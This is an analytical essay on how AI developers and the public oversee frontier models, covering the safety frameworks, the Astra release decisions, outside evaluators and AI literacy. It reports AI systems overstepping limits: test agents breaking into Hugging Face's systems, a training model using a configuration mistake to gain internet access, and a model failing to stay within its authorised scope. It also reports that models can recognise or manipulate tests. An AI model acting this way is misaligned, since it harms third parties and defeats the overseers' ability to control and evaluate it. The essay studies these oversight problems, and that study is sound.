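Amsterdam could test Smart Check on the one job it had built the model to do. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can't test every job, because customers may use it to write poems, manage a warehouse or look for holes in a bank's security. Before they release a model outside the company, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, therefore concentrate on whether it could help to cause a catastrophe and what would prevent that.

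### Thresholds and the people who apply them

Both companies have written frameworks with similar steps. The developer describes dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. It tests a new model against the thresholds, adds safeguards if the model has reached one, and writes a report on the evidence. Named people then decide whether to go ahead. Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company that has just spent heavily on a model to persuade itself that the dangers are acceptable.

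The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds.

| Developer and threshold | What the developer commits itself to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Not deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI: Critical | Meet that standard during development too, even with no plans to deploy the model |
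| Anthropic: help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve existing protections, such as filters on dangerous answers |
| Anthropic: a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Anthropic: systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk |
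| Anthropic: automation of AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, assess the models' behaviour, pursue ambitious security projects, and have an outside party review its reports |

OpenAI's commitments are stricter in form because they forbid something until a condition is met, but the people who apply them decide what "sufficiently" means. Most of Anthropic's commitments concern what it will do and publish, not when it will stop. Anthropic also recommends more demanding standards for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that a developer's models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it does not promise to follow them alone.

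Some thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is crossed if models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. If the effective computing power behind its models grew 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The threshold now isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to leave overall progress unchanged. Anthropic published both changes with its reasons, but a developer that can redefine a threshold as its models improve has not really fixed it in advance.

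At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case for release depends heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. These arrangements partly meet the tracing condition, because particular people have to read the evidence and answer for the result. But the same people run a business that earns money from releases. As a partial check, Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches anonymously.

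### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections when it removed this promise. The company replaced it with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that it can miss without having to pause.

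Two narrower promises to delay remain, and both concern only models that have passed the threshold for automated research. Under the first, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If its lead were six months and the safety work took nine, it could go ahead with the work unfinished. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that their models are safe, it will delay until its own precautions are as good, though a single competitor unable to make that case would release Anthropic from the promise.

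Readers of the old policy had reason to expect a firmer commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and accepts that the company was responsible for this, but defends the change, having felt that some of the old requirements had distorted safety work. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, and the clarification gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

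### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

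Waiting for certainty would have defeated the purpose of a threshold that applies during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives this preliminary evidence and a July security incident as the two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards throughout training. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

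On 1 September, OpenAI firmly concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model, but also that its safeguards were good enough for release. In one expert-led assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and later to more people who defend computer systems. Other users would get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with monitors that could stop it. Releasing in steps preserves some option value, because OpenAI can widen access later but cannot undo an attack.

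The monitors will also stop some harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the interruptions may affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI set a low threshold for intervening, which makes sense if a missed attack does far more harm than an interrupted task. The monitoring also adds an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

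When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. Still, the refusal rate alone would not justify the release, and OpenAI did not claim that it did.

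OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, gives it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date (the most likely to act as its developers intend), partly because it did stay within its scope. If the report is right, the original's good behaviour was a poor predictor of the next version's. The decision also shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a release for safety reasons, though OpenAI could still sell the original Astra in the meantime.

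### Harm that begins before release

A decision about release can come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not working for a customer, so withholding a product would not have prevented the break-in. After later tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its released products would have stopped it. Testing can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, since testers may remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

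A similar problem appeared on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Like a better off switch for Wiener's bottle-maker, the control room helps people act sooner but doesn't help them notice trouble sooner.

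OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits it cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI.

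Anthropic's rules on internal use are weaker on timing. If the company decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, by which time the model may have been in use for weeks.

### Why tests forecast imperfectly

Tests cover few of the situations a model will be used in. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 100 times a day. The developer would need to test it on about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem even once, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones customers set.

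Developers can look for harmful behaviour deliberately instead of sampling at random. After the July incident, OpenAI built tests with honeypots, fake targets that tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, pursued them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The comparison is impressive, but a model would also avoid the honeypots if it recognised them as traps.

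Models can recognise tests to some extent. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The experiment did not measure whether models behave better when they know they are being tested, and its models are now old. Anthropic does not guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage, and one reason it gives is that its models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests. Developers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but only if the model writes down what it is acting on.

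A model can also become too capable for a test to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires, and it may mean that the model saw the answers in training. OpenAI suspected that Astra had, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra used two flaws that nobody had known about. The new test was informative, but it was small, and the next model may be too capable for it as well.

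Testers can underestimate a model by not trying hard enough. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques that a determined criminal would use, such as letting the model reason step by step or try several times. Anthropic thought the omissions had probably not made much difference. By February 2026 it had a deeper problem with its threshold for AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was a sensible response to an unclear result, but the report depends on much the same judgments.

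### Who outside the developer can check

An outsider who checks a developer's judgment needs access to the evidence and enough independence to report bad news. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already said it would set up a similar programme. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

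Critics say this falls short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Limits on talking to employees matter because employees often know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. OpenAI replied that evaluators can request further conversations, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

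*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers will at least be able to see where evidence is missing.

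Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But neither they nor OpenAI's evaluators can stop a release. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, both groups may gain epistemic access, but they have causal power only through the people who read their reports.

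Government institutes depend less on developers' goodwill for their income, but they have had similarly little power. In 2024, the British and American AI institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Both found that they could routinely get around the safeguards they tested, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The release was defensible because the model's abilities were so limited. The same finding should matter more for a more dangerous model, but the institutes took part by agreement and could only have advised against release.

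The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026, includes a commitment to independent assessments of their safety controls. OpenAI presents its evaluators as part of meeting that commitment. The accord is voluntary, so a company that let its assessments lapse would risk embarrassment rather than a penalty, whereas laws can impose penalties. OpenAI has published a separate framework to show how its practices meet a Californian transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) calls the older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of this one. In November, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A court can deter negligence by punishing it, but it acts only after the harm has happened.

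The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers want public bodies to assess AI earlier and independently of the companies that develop it. In their joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 16 November 2026), they recommend letting lower-risk uses advance quickly while requiring stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to build the capacity to carry out these independent assessments.

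Matching the pace of deployment to how easily it can be reversed is close to Collingridge's advice, and it suits a hospital or a bank that adopts a model for one purpose. This is harder for a developer, because it releases the same model for harmless and dangerous uses at once. One option is to limit particular functions, as with Astra. Independent evaluation also requires both expertise and access, since a European laboratory cannot test an unreleased American model unless it is given access. Some governments are pressing for both. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, while Hungary proposed a team of evaluators with security clearance.

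### Whether one developer's delay helps

Anthropic dropped its pledge mainly because of competition. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

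The argument has some force, but every developer can use it, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. The way to get developers to delay depends on how they value the possible outcomes. Suppose a developer values the outcome at 3 if it and its rival both delay, 1 if both hurry, and 0 if it delays alone. If it values hurrying alone at 2, it prefers delaying together, and it does better to delay whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to delay too. Verification may then be enough, because it lets each developer see that the other is waiting. If the developer values hurrying alone at 4, it does better to hurry whatever its rival does, and it will delay only if a rule reduces the value of hurrying by more than 1.

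Developers probably differ in how willing they are to delay, and their willingness may change as the potential reward grows. Two delays in 2026 are evidence against the claim that no company can delay alone. OpenAI stopped training without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But both delays were short, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would wait a year.

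Both companies have asked for shared rules. Around the start of December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws on the pace of development. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that ministers from several European countries called for an international agreement. Sceptics may suspect leading companies of wanting rules that suit them. A rule that binds only some countries could also let the others take the lead.

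Developers that agree on shared limits also need a common way to measure their models. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A developer's models could therefore become more dangerous while still measuring below the limit, and its rivals would have no good way to tell.

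Altman and Brockman want limits because, they argue, even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. This is nearly Wiener's third premise. They add that society should decide how far to let such systems go, but they leave open how anyone would enforce the decision and what part governments would play.

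## Educating the public and its representatives

Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. In a democracy, that means voters and the legislators they elect, most of whom will never oversee an AI system. A trained overseer can correct a system's output, but someone else has usually decided what the system is for and how many cases she must check in an hour. If nobody outside the organisation can question those decisions, training overseers does little to address the problem of a system that should not have been adopted.

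| Group | What they can decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Whom to elect and what to complain about | Which public decisions AI affects, who suffers from its errors and who answers for them |
| Legislators | What the law demands of providers and deployers | Where oversight tends to fail, what evidence to ask for and which advisers have an interest in the answer |
| Buyers | Whether an organisation adopts a system | How often it is wrong on cases like theirs, whether their staff can catch the errors and how to leave the contract |
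| Affected people | Whether to contest a result | That a system was involved, which facts about them it used, and where and by when to object |

People can check or contest an AI system's decisions without knowing how developers build the model. A bank manager who can't code can still ask for the scoring system's error rate and test whether her clerk's changes to the scores correct more errors than they introduce. A refused loan applicant can contest her score without knowing what a neural network is, but she needs to know that a computer scored her and that her file still lists a debt she has repaid.

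Anyone who informs the public also has to allow for how well people read. OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that 26% of adults in the participating member countries, most of which are rich, scored at or below Level 1 in literacy. People at Level 1 can find information in a text of up to a few hundred words if the question points to it plainly and the text contains little distracting information. If a bank uses a ten-page notice to explain how it scores applicants, only some of them will understand it.

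### AI literacy in schools

Schools reach almost everyone, but years before their pupils vote or borrow money. On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD launched a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the 2025 draft (OECD and European Commission, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, 2026). The framework's four domains are engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD*).

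In the draft, pupils were to decide whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output, and whether a task suits AI at all. Overseers make the same kinds of decisions on a larger scale. The European Commission's *Empowering learners for the age of AI* (2025) still called the fourth domain "design AI". The newer term, "shape", suits citizens better, since few pupils will ever design a system but all of them may have a say in how others use one. The framework comes with classroom examples and serves as a common reference, so its effect will depend on which countries put it into their curricula and train teachers to use it.

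In 2029, PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy, which should make it easier to see what pupils have learned. The Australian research council ACER will run the test in more than 90 countries and economies. Pupils will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools, according to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. This measures literacy better than a questionnaire does, because it records what pupils do instead of how skilled they feel.

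If the AI literacy results follow the schedule of the 2025 round, teachers will receive them in 2030 or 2031, by which time the tools may have changed. The OECD published the first results of PISA 2025 in September 2026 and plans to publish the full results of that round's digital assessment in May 2027. A survey of this kind also can't show which lessons worked. In the 2025 round, OECD (2026) found that frequent AI users who used it to help them learn, and whose teachers had shown them how to assess its information, tended to do better than those without such guidance. The guidance may have helped, but schools that offer it may also be better in other ways.

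### Knowledge, judgement and confidence

Finland has one of the best-known national programmes for adults. In 2018 the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched *Elements of AI*, a free online course, with the aim of reaching 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. They succeeded, and in 2019 the Finnish government offered the course to the rest of the European Union, hoping to reach 1% of its population, or about 4.5 million people, by the end of 2021. By 2024 the organisers counted a little over a million sign-ups worldwide.

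This is a large audience for a course on AI, but a sign-up shows only that someone was interested. To find out whether a course helps people oversee AI, an evaluator has to test whether they can explain how a system fails or, better, whether they reject its output when it does. Asking how confident they feel is easier but isn't very informative, since self-rated AI literacy barely matched test results in the studies that Verí pooled. Confidence can even rise as knowledge falls. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food knew the least about the science but thought they knew the most.

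Some of the firmest evidence on judgement comes from lessons about online information in general. Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) tested six 50-minute lessons in an American school district that taught pupils to read laterally, which means leaving an unfamiliar website to look it up elsewhere. The 271 pupils who took the lessons improved more at judging the credibility of online material than 228 pupils in ordinary classes. The groups were matched but not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may have come from the schools or teachers.

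Shorter lessons can also help, though not everywhere. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people a list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5%, and some of the improvement remained weeks later. Among highly educated internet users in India, the gain was 17.5% and did not last, and a sample from a largely rural part of northern India showed no effect. A government that tested such a campaign only on people who are easy to reach online would overestimate its effect on everyone else.

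### Technical advice for legislators

Legislators may vote on medicines, missiles and AI in the same month, and they don't have time to study each subject in depth. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study such subjects on its behalf. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, formed its board. Congressional committees requested studies, and OTA's staff carried them out with advice from outside panels of researchers, companies and interest groups. The reports usually set out several policy options without recommending one. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the office stayed neutral partly to survive, because neutrality let it serve both parties.

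One of OTA's roughly 750 studies, published in 1983, examined the polygraph, which raises much the same problem as an AI system that screens employees. OTA found little evidence that polygraphs worked for screening, and warned that they were most likely to implicate innocent people when used that way. Screening produces many false accusations because most of the people tested are innocent. If 20 of 1,000 employees are thieves, a test that correctly classifies 90% of thieves and 90% of honest employees will flag 18 thieves and 98 honest employees.

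In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. OTA's study can't be the whole reason, because it examined the government's plans to test more of its own employees, and the law exempted the government. But it gave legislators an account of the evidence, and neither employers nor polygraph makers had paid for the study.

The Republicans who won control of Congress in the 1994 elections closed OTA in September 1995 as part of cuts to Congress's own budget. The office cost about $20 million a year. Critics said it duplicated other agencies' work and was too slow. The second complaint had some substance, because a full study could take up to two years and members often needed an answer before the next vote.

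Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. An attempt to do so in 2019 failed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now does part of OTA's work. It began technology assessments in 2002, expanded them with a dedicated team in 2019 and has since published several on AI. The British Parliament has had its own office since 1989, best known for briefings of about four pages. Members can read these on the way to a debate, but they are too short for much original analysis.

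### Citizen panels

Technical advisers can tell legislators how often a system is likely to be wrong, but they have no special authority on which errors people should have to accept. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a body set up by parliament, held a consensus conference on gene technology to hear from citizens on such questions. At these conferences, about 15 lay people spend two weekends reading briefings and preparing questions. They then question experts in public for several days and write a report. The experts may correct factual mistakes in the report but can't change its conclusions.

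Richard Sclove (1996), in *Town Meetings on Technology*, credits conferences of the late 1980s with influencing the Danish parliament to limit genetic screening in hiring and insurance, and to exclude genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology research programme. Denmark withdrew the board's state funding in 2012, and the board continued as an independent foundation. OTA and the Danish board had influence because legislators had asked for their advice, and both lost their public funding when legislators no longer wanted to pay for it.

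Two British juries on AI in 2019 show how a panel's conclusions can reach policy. The Information Commissioner's Office and a health research centre in Manchester wanted to know how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. They convened one jury in Coventry and one in Manchester, each with 18 people who met for five days. After hearing from expert witnesses, the jurors compared three imaginary AI systems, the most accurate of which was the least able to explain its decisions. They considered two medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, as well as recruitment and criminal justice.

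Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report that jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in the medical cases. In the other two cases, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations could help people find and correct bias. Their choice in the medical cases is defensible even when oversight is the goal, because explanations did not significantly improve the joint results of people and AI in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

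The regulator published the juries' findings in June 2019. In May 2020, it and the Alan Turing Institute issued guidance advising organisations to fit their explanations of AI decisions to the setting and to what is at stake for the person. The jurors' main conclusion had become part of official advice. But the guidance isn't binding, and the regulator had also consulted industry, so it is hard to say how much difference the jurors made.

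Timing can limit a panel's influence further. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, invited 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends. European negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could at most influence what came afterwards. Panels also educate very few people. A voter who wasn't on the Coventry panel learned nothing about explanations there, though she could still take its verdict seriously because it came from ordinary people who had heard the evidence.

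### Mulgan on declining public reasoning

All of these efforts assume that people can follow a well-presented argument. Geoff Mulgan, who once ran the British prime minister's strategy unit, argues in *The Case for Cognitive Rearmament* (2026) that machines are getting better at reasoning while people may be getting worse at it and easier to manipulate. He wants schools to teach critical thinking from the primary years and public broadcasters to treat adult education as one of their main duties. He also calls for new institutions to counter deepfakes and new laws against large-scale lying.

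He writes that PISA scores peaked in 2012 and then fell sharply in reading, mathematics and science. The fall was sharp in reading and mathematics but smaller in science. Between 2015 and 2025, scores across OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, which OECD equates with about one and a half years of learning, and by 22 points in mathematics, which it equates with just over one year. Science scores fell by only 7 points, according to OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, and were stable from 2022 to 2025. Countries outside the OECD had smaller declines in reading and mathematics. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* places the peak in reading around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have started the decline.

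Mulgan also writes that 25% of adults in high-income countries, and 35% in the United States, are now unable to use "mathematical reasoning when reviewing and evaluating the validity of statements". OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* (2024) includes this phrase in a list of what adults at numeracy Level 2 can do, and 25% is the share who scored below that level. A level sums up performance on many kinds of task, so the survey doesn't show that a quarter of adults lack this skill.

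The American figure is plausible, since the US statistics agency NCES reported that 30% had low numeracy in 2012–14, and the share has risen since. The word "now" is more doubtful for rich countries in general. OECD's *How many adults have low skills and why does it matter* reports that over a decade the share of adults with low literacy or numeracy rose significantly in 11 of 27 countries, including the United States, and fell significantly only in Denmark and Finland. Mulgan praises both countries for teaching children about disinformation, but such lessons can't explain much of a change among adults aged 16 to 65.

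Mulgan's evidence for declining civility is weaker. He cites a finding that most Americans think their fellow citizens are morally bad. In *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, a Pew Research Center report by Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), 53% of American adults gave that answer. Pew had never asked the question before, and Evans and colleagues say they don't know whether the opinion is new. Mulgan gives no source for his claim that IQ has fallen in several rich countries, although tests of Danish conscripts show a decline from the late 1990s.

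His concern about schools is well supported, but none of these figures measures whether adults have become worse at judging public claims. One in five 15-year-olds in OECD countries is now a low performer in all three subjects, up from 16% in 2022. The school results still matter for oversight, because a lesson on AI will not help pupils much if they can't follow a written explanation of a decision or compare two error rates.

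### Objections to education as a remedy

More information does not reliably change people's views or bring them closer together. RevDem's *The Aspasia Project* (2025) calls it a paradox that people have more trustworthy knowledge available than ever but seem unable to use it well in public debate. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults and found that those with the most scientific knowledge and numerical skill were the most divided over the risks of climate change. People who are good with evidence can use that skill to defend what their side already believes.

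This is a reason to doubt that education will produce agreement about AI, but oversight doesn't need agreement. Two legislators can disagree about whether a welfare agency should use fraud software while both insist on knowing how many innocent people it flags. The format of the education also seems to matter. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a weekend of discussion with balanced briefings, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Giving every voter such a weekend would be far too expensive, which is a reason to use panels of voters for a few important decisions.

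The researcher danah boyd warned in 2018 that telling people to question everything may lead them to distrust reliable sources too. Such teaching may make people more skeptical without making them better at telling true from false, so an evaluation should also count how many true statements and correct AI outputs they reject.

A different complaint is that literacy campaigns shift responsibility from companies to users. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer can say that users should have learned to check it. Companies have a reason to fund lessons rather than change their products, and CodeAI, the American organisation that supported the school framework, has received large donations from technology companies. This doesn't prove that the framework favours them. There are also harms that users can't detect themselves. No amount of education would let a refused applicant discover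 from her own case that a bank's system discriminates, because the pattern appears only across thousands of files, which a regulator can obtain but she can't.

Education can also help people see what they should demand from companies. When the US Congress learned that polygraphs were unreliable for screening job applicants, it put the duty on employers rather than requiring applicants to understand the machines or learn how to pass a test. Voters who know how often overseers miss errors could likewise support Green's demand for evidence that oversight works.

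Sceptics can still say that citizens have to rely on experts however much they learn. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that even scientists must accept most of what they know on other people's authority. Readers of a developer's safety report can't repeat the tests, and most couldn't judge the methods.

People can still learn something about whom to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed clues that a lay person can use, including how well an expert answers opponents, whether other experts agree, what interests the expert has and how often the expert has been right before. Using these clues is partly a separate skill from knowing the subject. When Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2017) watched people judge unfamiliar websites, professional fact-checkers were faster and reached sounder conclusions than historians and Stanford students,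 because they left the site to find out who was behind it.

Some of these clues are hard to use in AI. Many of the people who know most about an advanced model work for the company that sells it, and experts who agree may be relying on the same tests. Nobody has a long record of predicting what such models will do. A legislator can still ask who paid for an assessment, what the assessors were not allowed to see, and whether they could publish a finding the developer disliked.

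The people affected by a system already in use have their own knowledge of its effects. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears the shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. A claimant may not know why software stopped her benefit, but she knows that her income hasn't changed. Officials can use that knowledge only if she knows where to report it and someone there has the time and authority to reopen her case.
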